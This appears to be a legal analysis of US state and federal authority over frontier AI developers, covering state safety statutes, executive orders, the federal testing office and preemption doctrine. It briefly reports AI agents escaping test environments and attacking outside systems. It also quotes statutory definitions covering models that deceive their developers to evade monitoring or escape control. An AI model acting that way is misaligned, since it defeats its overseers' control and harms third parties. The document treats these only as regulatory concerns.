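# State authority over frontier AI developers: preemption, federal-state agreements and the limits of state law

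## Who can make rules for AI developers in the United States

In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence. The Constitution sets the terms on which they share that power, and they have been in open dispute about it since the middle of 2025. States have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. In early December 2026, state lawmakers, industry and privacy advocates were still arguing over what such a law should do to state rules, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The President and federal agencies have meanwhile tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists their main attempts as an executive order, a policy framework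 and a proposed agency statement, and notes that none is a statute. This matters because whether a company has to obey a government document depends largely on what kind of document it is.

The dispute most affects frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. (A deployer puts a model to use, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with one.) A law has to say which companies it covers, and a common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed in 2026, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same compute figure.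 Compute only approximates what a model can do, since a better training method gets more capability out of fewer operations, but a company can count the operations before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, uses a different test. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities.

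### General power and listed powers

A state legislature has a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, known as the police power, and does not need a grant from the US Constitution to use it. States use this power to license doctors, inspect restaurants and set building codes, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the Supreme Court held that it extended to compulsory smallpox vaccination. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan for an AI model is, on its face, an ordinary use of the power. But a state law must respect the state's own constitution and the rights that the federal Constitution protects, including free speech, and courts also strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily.

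Congress, by contrast, can legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists. The important one for AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which courts have read broadly since the late 1930s. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in all fifty is plainly in interstate commerce, so Congress could almost certainly regulate frontier developers directly. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, because it is a national market with high up-front costs and much the same product everywhere, and because the federal government was building expertise in it.

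The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it, and treaties the supreme law of the land. A valid federal law therefore overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. In the classic case, *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), New York had granted a monopoly of steamboat traffic in its waters, and Thomas Gibbons ran a rival boat under a federal licence for the coasting trade. The Supreme Court held that the federal statute behind his licence prevailed over the state monopoly.

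The Supremacy Clause gives force only to valid federal law, so somebody with the power to make federal law must first have made one. If Congress has not legislated, the clause alone does not affect a state statute. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there.

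Congress has seldom taken a whole subject away from the states. In 1967 it overrode state limits on vehicle pollution but let California, which already had its own, apply for a waiver. When it wrote national rules for nutrition labels, it let the states enforce those rules but not change them. So one government can enforce rules that another wrote, and both can regulate the same industry.

### What each kind of instrument can do

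Governments issue many documents that look like rules. The table ranks the main kinds by force, meaning how far each one binds people who never agreed to it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Everyone within its terms | The agency or attorney general that the statute names; private parties, if it lets them sue |
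| Legislative rule | An agency, under power that a statute gives it | Everyone within its terms, and the agency itself | Usually the agency, through penalties or in court |
| Guidance or policy statement | An agency | Nobody outside the agency | Nobody directly; the agency must rest its case on a statute or a legislative rule |
| Executive order | The President, or a governor within a state | Officials of the executive branch | The President or governor, as their superior |
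| Contract | The parties | The parties | Any party, in court |
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | The parties | The parties, if its terms and the authority behind it make it binding | A party, if it binds; otherwise nobody |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often at a government's invitation | Nobody, as law | Nobody directly |

Statutes and legislative rules both legally bind a company even if it objects, but an agency can make such rules only under a statute because it has no lawmaking power of its own. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, follows the usual design, in which Congress creates a duty and an agency fills in the details. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. Developers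 would have to give the NSA access to those models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days.

Agencies normally fill in the details of a statute through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and cites its legal authority. Anyone may then comment, including developers and states. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A company harmed by the rule can ask a court to set it aside on the grounds that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a required step or failed to explain its decision.

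The procedure exists because agency officials are not elected. It gives the people who will live under a rule a chance to be heard before it becomes law, and it gives judges a written record against which to check the result. The agency also learns about the industry. The process often takes more than a year, which helps explain the appeal of instruments that require less procedure.

An agency uses guidance and policy statements to announce how it reads the law or how it means to use its discretion. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets it issue them without notice and comment because they bind no one outside the agency. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the proposal, a federal regulatory scheme displaces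 statutes such as Colorado's AI Act by implication wherever the two conflict. Asking for comments does not turn the statement into a legislative rule, and if the FTC adopts it, a court will still have to decide whether any federal statute displaces the state law in question. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC on 31 July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

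An executive order is an instruction from the President to the people who work for him. Most of Executive Order 14409 assigns tasks to named officials, with deadlines. One task was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In early May, press reports said the administration was considering a mandatory review by executive order, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The law firm Pillsbury mentions reports that the White House edited the text to meet industry concerns. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News found in September that the White House had not released it, as described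 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A later order, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, shows the limits of such orders even more clearly. It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, explains that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI. Some executive orders do bind companies, such as those imposing economic sanctions, but only because a statute gives the President that power.

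Contracts rank below executive orders in the table only because of their narrow reach. A contract is much stronger than guidance against a party that has signed it, because the other side can sue to enforce it. Governments can therefore use contracts to get parties to agree to terms they could not impose. For example, Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, offered states access to some federal grants if they entered a binding agreement not to enforce those laws during the grant period, as Roll Call reported in *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*.

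Calling a document a memorandum of understanding (MOU) does not determine whether it is binding. Some MOUs are contracts, and many only record an intention to cooperate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists an MOU between its AI testing office and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement. Such an agreement may well affect which models agencies buy, but it does not bind developers that are not parties to it.

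On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Arnold & Porter warn that commitments of this kind can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A pledge can therefore gain some indirect legal weight, because reasonable conduct is the usual standard in a negligence suit.

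### The federal testing office and its missing statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that deals most closely with frontier developers, has only the weaker instruments. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026, but the older abbreviation is still in use.

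NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's tasks as developing guidelines, helping with voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. None of these tasks lets the office demand a model, order a test or stop a release, so its work with developers depends on their consent. Major developers have still cooperated. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware put the office's total at more than 40 assessments.

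The federal AI center exists by a decision of the Commerce Department, which a later secretary could reverse. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center by statute. In late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill that would do this, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress sits on 3 January. No such bill had become law by early December 2026. The center meanwhile runs on $10 million a year and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House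 office.

A founding statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not by itself give the office any authority over companies. To give it that authority, Congress would have to put duties on developers, as the Gottheimer bill would.

### The dispute from July 2025 to December 2026

Most of the dates below come from Broadband Breakfast and its companion article, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports on the June draft, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers the election.

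- **1 July 2025:** the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws.
- **12 February 2026:** the White House writes to the Utah Senate's majority leader against HB 286, which later dies in that chamber.
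- **20 March 2026:** the White House publishes a legislative framework for a single national standard.
- **14 May 2026:** Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act before any court rules on the challenges by xAI and the Justice Department.
- **4 June 2026:** news breaks of a bipartisan House proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years.
- **1 July 2026:** the FTC seeks comment on its proposed preemption statement.
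- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar some state duties on developers.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of the next Congress.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan releases an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand.
- **Early December 2026:** Congress still has no comprehensive AI statute to its name.

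States have a general power to legislate, and the federal government has so far responded mostly with measures that do not bind private companies. This raises three questions. What may a state require of a frontier developer? Which federal acts can block those requirements? Where no government has made a binding rule, can an agreement substitute for one?

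## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

Three states now have general safety laws for frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and National Law Review lists it among the state AI laws in force since 1 January 2026. New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text with California's before the act took effect, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) shows that the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The three statutes share most of their definitions almost word for word. Their texts appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's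 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Law firms disagree about whether the three laws form a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead says the Illinois law adds to a patchwork. The texts of the laws fit the harmonised reading better, because a developer can write one safety framework for all three states. Where the laws differ, as on deadlines and audits, it can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest requirement.

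### Who has to comply

All three laws cover models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, so it can have duties before the model is finished. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a large company therefore counts as large. New York's original text also set a $100 million threshold for training cost, which the amendment dropped.

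Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to seek a fine against a smaller company that broke the law by hiding an incident.

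The laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
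- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Biased hiring tools, invasions of privacy and most consumer fraud fall outside this definition, so other state laws have to deal with them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
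| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
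| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State duties that a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |

A state can require a company to disclose information, to let an outsider check its work, or to change the model itself. These requirements invite different legal challenges. Forcing a company to publish information raises free-speech questions, for example, while ordering it to change a product sold nationwide is more likely to raise questions about interstate commerce.

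### Duties to disclose

The three laws mostly require disclosure. Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. New York requires the description to be "in detail". None of the statutes sets the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous or prescribes a particular safeguard.

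The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes items such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. A company can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

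Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must normally send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use for their own work and have not released. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The public gets only an annual summary of them, without names, which California is due to start publishing in January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this approach by arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and governments lack evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results. Officials use the disclosures to check the companies' claims and, later, to write better policy. The report concedes that California needs more outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

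The problem with incidents lies in the definition. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

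Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company, which loses $40 million, and nobody is hurt. The two categories that depend on death or injury would not apply, and the loss is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it had. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), which covered the governor's response, pointed to SB 53's high bar for reporting.

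The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

New York and Illinois add a registration duty. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither statute expressly lets officials reject a complete statement because they think the model is dangerous. New York's office has a general power to make rules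 and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it can expand the disclosure duties there without new legislation.

### Duties to undergo an audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi and colleagues note. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result.

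The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

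The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor does not have to test the model independently or judge whether the company's safety thresholds are sensible, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit is still useful, because the public otherwise has little way to tell whether a company has followed its framework.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It expressly allows developers to operate without engaging one. Commissioning an audit may help a developer somewhat in court, because the audit is relevant, though not conclusive,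 evidence in a lawsuit over harm from its AI.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow independence rules, such as a ban on negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

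On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave California's Government Operations Agency earlier deadlines. The deadline for the SB 813 criteria moved from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the registry moved from January 2029 to December 2027. The order could not bring forward the statutory ban on unregistered auditors, which still begins in 2029.

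### Duties to change a model

None of the three frontier laws lets an official order a developer to retrain, restrict or shut down a model because it is dangerous. The closest they come is requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. For example, if a large developer's framework commits it to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place, and it releases such a model without them, it breaks state law and can be fined.

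A defender of the laws can argue that this is not a state rule about how to build models, because the state only holds a company to its public commitments and the company can change its framework if it gives reasons. This defence is weaker because the company must have a framework and the statutes require it to address thresholds and safeguards, so the company could not easily avoid making some commitment. Still, the state has chosen neither the threshold nor the safeguards, which makes the duty much lighter than a technical standard.

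California has considered going further before. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. His order of September 2026 reopened the question. It asked for advice by 16 November on whether state law should:

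- require large developers to have independent verification organizations on site to conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
- require independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include more cases of loss of control.

Four outside experts advised on the resulting recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November. They go well beyond disclosure. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could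 also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Such an order could work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recall weights that outsiders had already downloaded.

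The experts recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, because an auditor who depends on a developer for work may hesitate to criticise it. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts also proposed a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, which would give California the shortest deadline of the three states instead of the longest. They also proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

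These recommendations, including the one about a shutdown mechanism, impose no duty on developers in California unless they become law. The state's lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and any that pass in the 2027 session will go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Officials often depend on insiders to learn that a developer isn't following its published framework. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

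These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so many engineers must rely on general whistleblower laws. The November recommendations would extend California's protections to contractors and former employees. An employee in California who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company then must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

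New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law protects workers who report dangers to public health or safety. Connecticut has no comparable framework law, but its whistleblower protections for employees of large frontier developers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to National Law Review.

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A developer can be sued for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaching its own framework, and in Illinois also for missing an audit. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to face it, so a single fine is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model. Repeated violations cost more, and a public finding that a developer broke its safety commitments could matter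 more to customers and investors than the fine.

### When a federal standard can satisfy state law

Each of the three laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic process in all of them:

1. A state agency recognises a federal standard that meets the conditions in the state law.
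2. A developer files a declaration that it intends to use that standard.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duty, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the ordinary state rules. The agency must withdraw or update its recognition if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

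In each state the agency may recognise "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" only if they impose or state incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and are intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. They do not have to require reports to the state, but New York requires developers to send it a copy of any federal incident report at the same time as they send the report to the federal government.

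Recognition in California and New York requires a regulation, which California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office "may adopt" but don't have to. Illinois's Act does not call for a regulation. It says the state's agency "shall designate" qualifying documents on its website, in consultation with the attorney general.

They also differ in what a developer gains. In California and New York, compliance with the federal standard replaces only the incident-reporting duties. In Illinois it can count as compliance with the whole Act, including frameworks and audits, but the conditions are correspondingly stricter. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law and require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. No current federal AI measure appears to meet these conditions, so the agency may have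 nothing to designate when the law takes effect in January.

Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses reduce the risk that courts will find that a future federal law implicitly preempts state laws, because a developer would not have to follow two sets of rules. This argument is strongest for incident reports. It does little to protect California's and New York's framework duties, which those states' clauses do not cover, and it does not protect state rules that a federal statute expressly bars.

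#### A voluntary testing agreement

A developer that has agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing office, examine its models before release would still have to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, even if it told CAISI. The agreement is between one company and one office, and it is hard to describe as a federal law, a regulation or a guidance document. It also need not contain any standard for reporting incidents after release. Even if it did, the state would first have to recognise it and the developer would have to file a declaration.

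The result could change if CAISI published general guidelines on incident reporting. The clauses cover documents that merely state standards, so the guidelines could qualify without being binding under federal law. If California recognised them by regulation, developers could choose to follow them. Only developers that had made that choice would violate California law by ignoring the guidelines.

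SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement were a binding contract and barred the company from sharing certain information, California's reporting duty might not apply to that information. The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception.

#### Standards that do not exist yet

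A state legislature can normally copy an existing federal rule into state law. Automatically adopting future federal rules is legally more doubtful, because it gives part of the state's lawmaking power to officials whom the state's voters and legislature do not control. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court interpreted a state land law's reference to a treaty to mean the treaty as it stood when the law was enacted, partly to avoid this problem. The New York and Illinois constitutions expressly allow state income tax laws to follow future changes in federal tax law, which suggests that their drafters thought permission was necessary or at least prudent.

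The equivalence clauses avoid most of the difficulty because they are an ordinary delegation to a state agency. The legislature has set the conditions, and the agency must check whether a specific federal document meets them before that document has any effect. A statute that automatically accepted every future federal AI standard would be much easier to challenge.

The federal government may revise a document after a state has recognised it. California and New York require the agency to revoke its regulation if the document no longer qualifies, but a weaker version might operate as state law until it does so. The agency can prevent this by recognising only a dated version and reviewing each revision before accepting it. California's general rules on agency regulations already require a regulation that incorporates another document to identify it by title and date.

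## When existing federal law displaces state law

Congress has never passed a statute aimed at frontier developers. A challenger who argues that federal law already displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law must therefore rely on an older federal statute or on the Constitution. Courts recognise three kinds of preemption, each with its own test.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

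In express preemption, the text of a federal statute bars states from making certain rules, and courts decide what that text covers. The newest leading case is the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and federal rules required Monsanto to use the approved label. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held, 7 to 2, that the verdict imposed such a requirement and that the statute therefore barred Durnell's claim. States may still ban Roundup, because the statute leaves the sale and use of pesticides to them.

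Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision that shields certain categories of state law from preemption. The 1986 immigration statute, for example, bars states from penalising employers who hire unauthorised workers, except through "licensing and similar laws". In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Supreme Court relied on that exception to let Arizona suspend the business licences of such employers.

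Courts can find field preemption without an express preemption clause. They infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, or when the federal interest is so dominant that the court assumes Congress meant to exclude the states. The leading modern case is *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Arizona had made it a state crime for a foreign national to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down because Congress had built a complete registration system. When Congress occupies a field, even a state rule identical to the federal one is invalid, because it would let the state prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute.

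The hard part for a challenger is showing where the field ends. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), three workers who had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms argued that federal immigration law protected them from state identity-theft charges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that tax withholding was not part of the federal system for checking who may work. In a similar dispute in 2019, the Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining because federal law regulates milling, enrichment and reactors but not mining on private land.

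Conflict preemption has two forms. Under the impossibility test, state law gives way if nobody could obey both it and federal law. The Supreme Court gave an example in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963): if federal law barred the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and California barred those with less than 8%, no grower could lawfully sell avocados in California. A state rule that is merely stricter does not create this conflict, because a company can obey both rules by following the stricter one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) notes that a state cannot defeat an impossibility claim by arguing that the company could stop selling the product.

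Under the obstacle test, federal law also displaces state law that obstructs what Congress set out to do, even if a company could obey both. *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) is the standard example. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the President tighten, ease or waive them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Massachusetts law undermined that flexibility, because the President could not offer Burma relief from penalties that a state controlled.

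A state law can also be an obstacle if Congress meant a federal standard to be a ceiling. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems while the technology was phased in. The Court held, 5 to 4, that a state duty to install airbags would defeat that plan and was therefore preempted, even though the federal statute had a savings clause for common-law suits.

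Two Justices want to abandon the obstacle test. In a concurrence to *Kansas v. Garcia*, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, called it judicial guesswork about purposes that Congress never enacted. Gorsuch had made a similar argument in the uranium case. He wrote that members of Congress want different things and the text records their compromise, which a judge may undo by looking past the text to a general goal. In that case, three other Justices, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, saw no reason to question the test because the company lost under it anyway.

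The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mainly by law professors, groups Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh as favoring broader preemption. These groupings are only a rough guide, since Kavanaugh joined Gorsuch's uranium opinion and Thomas voted for Monsanto. They suggest that a challenge to a state AI law would be much more likely to succeed if it relied on an express preemption clause than on a general federal purpose.

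### The presumption against preemption

A court's starting assumption can decide a close preemption case. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court said that courts should assume a federal statute does not displace the states' historic police powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), it added that if a preemption clause has two plausible readings, a court should choose the one that preserves state law. The Court repeated the *Rice* assumption in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

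The presumption has weakened since then. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court said that it does not apply the presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause, and instead looks to the plain wording. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this covers health and safety laws, to which the presumption originally applied. Justice Thomas objects to the presumption on historical grounds. The Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding", and he argues that founding-era lawyers understood such words as an instruction to judges not to strain to reconcile a new law with an old one.

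The presumption may also not apply where the federal government has long been the main regulator. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court declined to apply it to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because Congress had regulated shipping since the first years of the republic. A developer would have a weak case for comparing frontier models to tankers, even if it stressed their role in defence, because Congress has no history of regulating model development. The Court has also applied the presumption to safety rules for heavily regulated products, including prescription drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The better view is that the presumption protects state frontier laws against claims of implied preemption, the only kind available while no federal statute expressly bars those laws.

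### No preemption without a federal law

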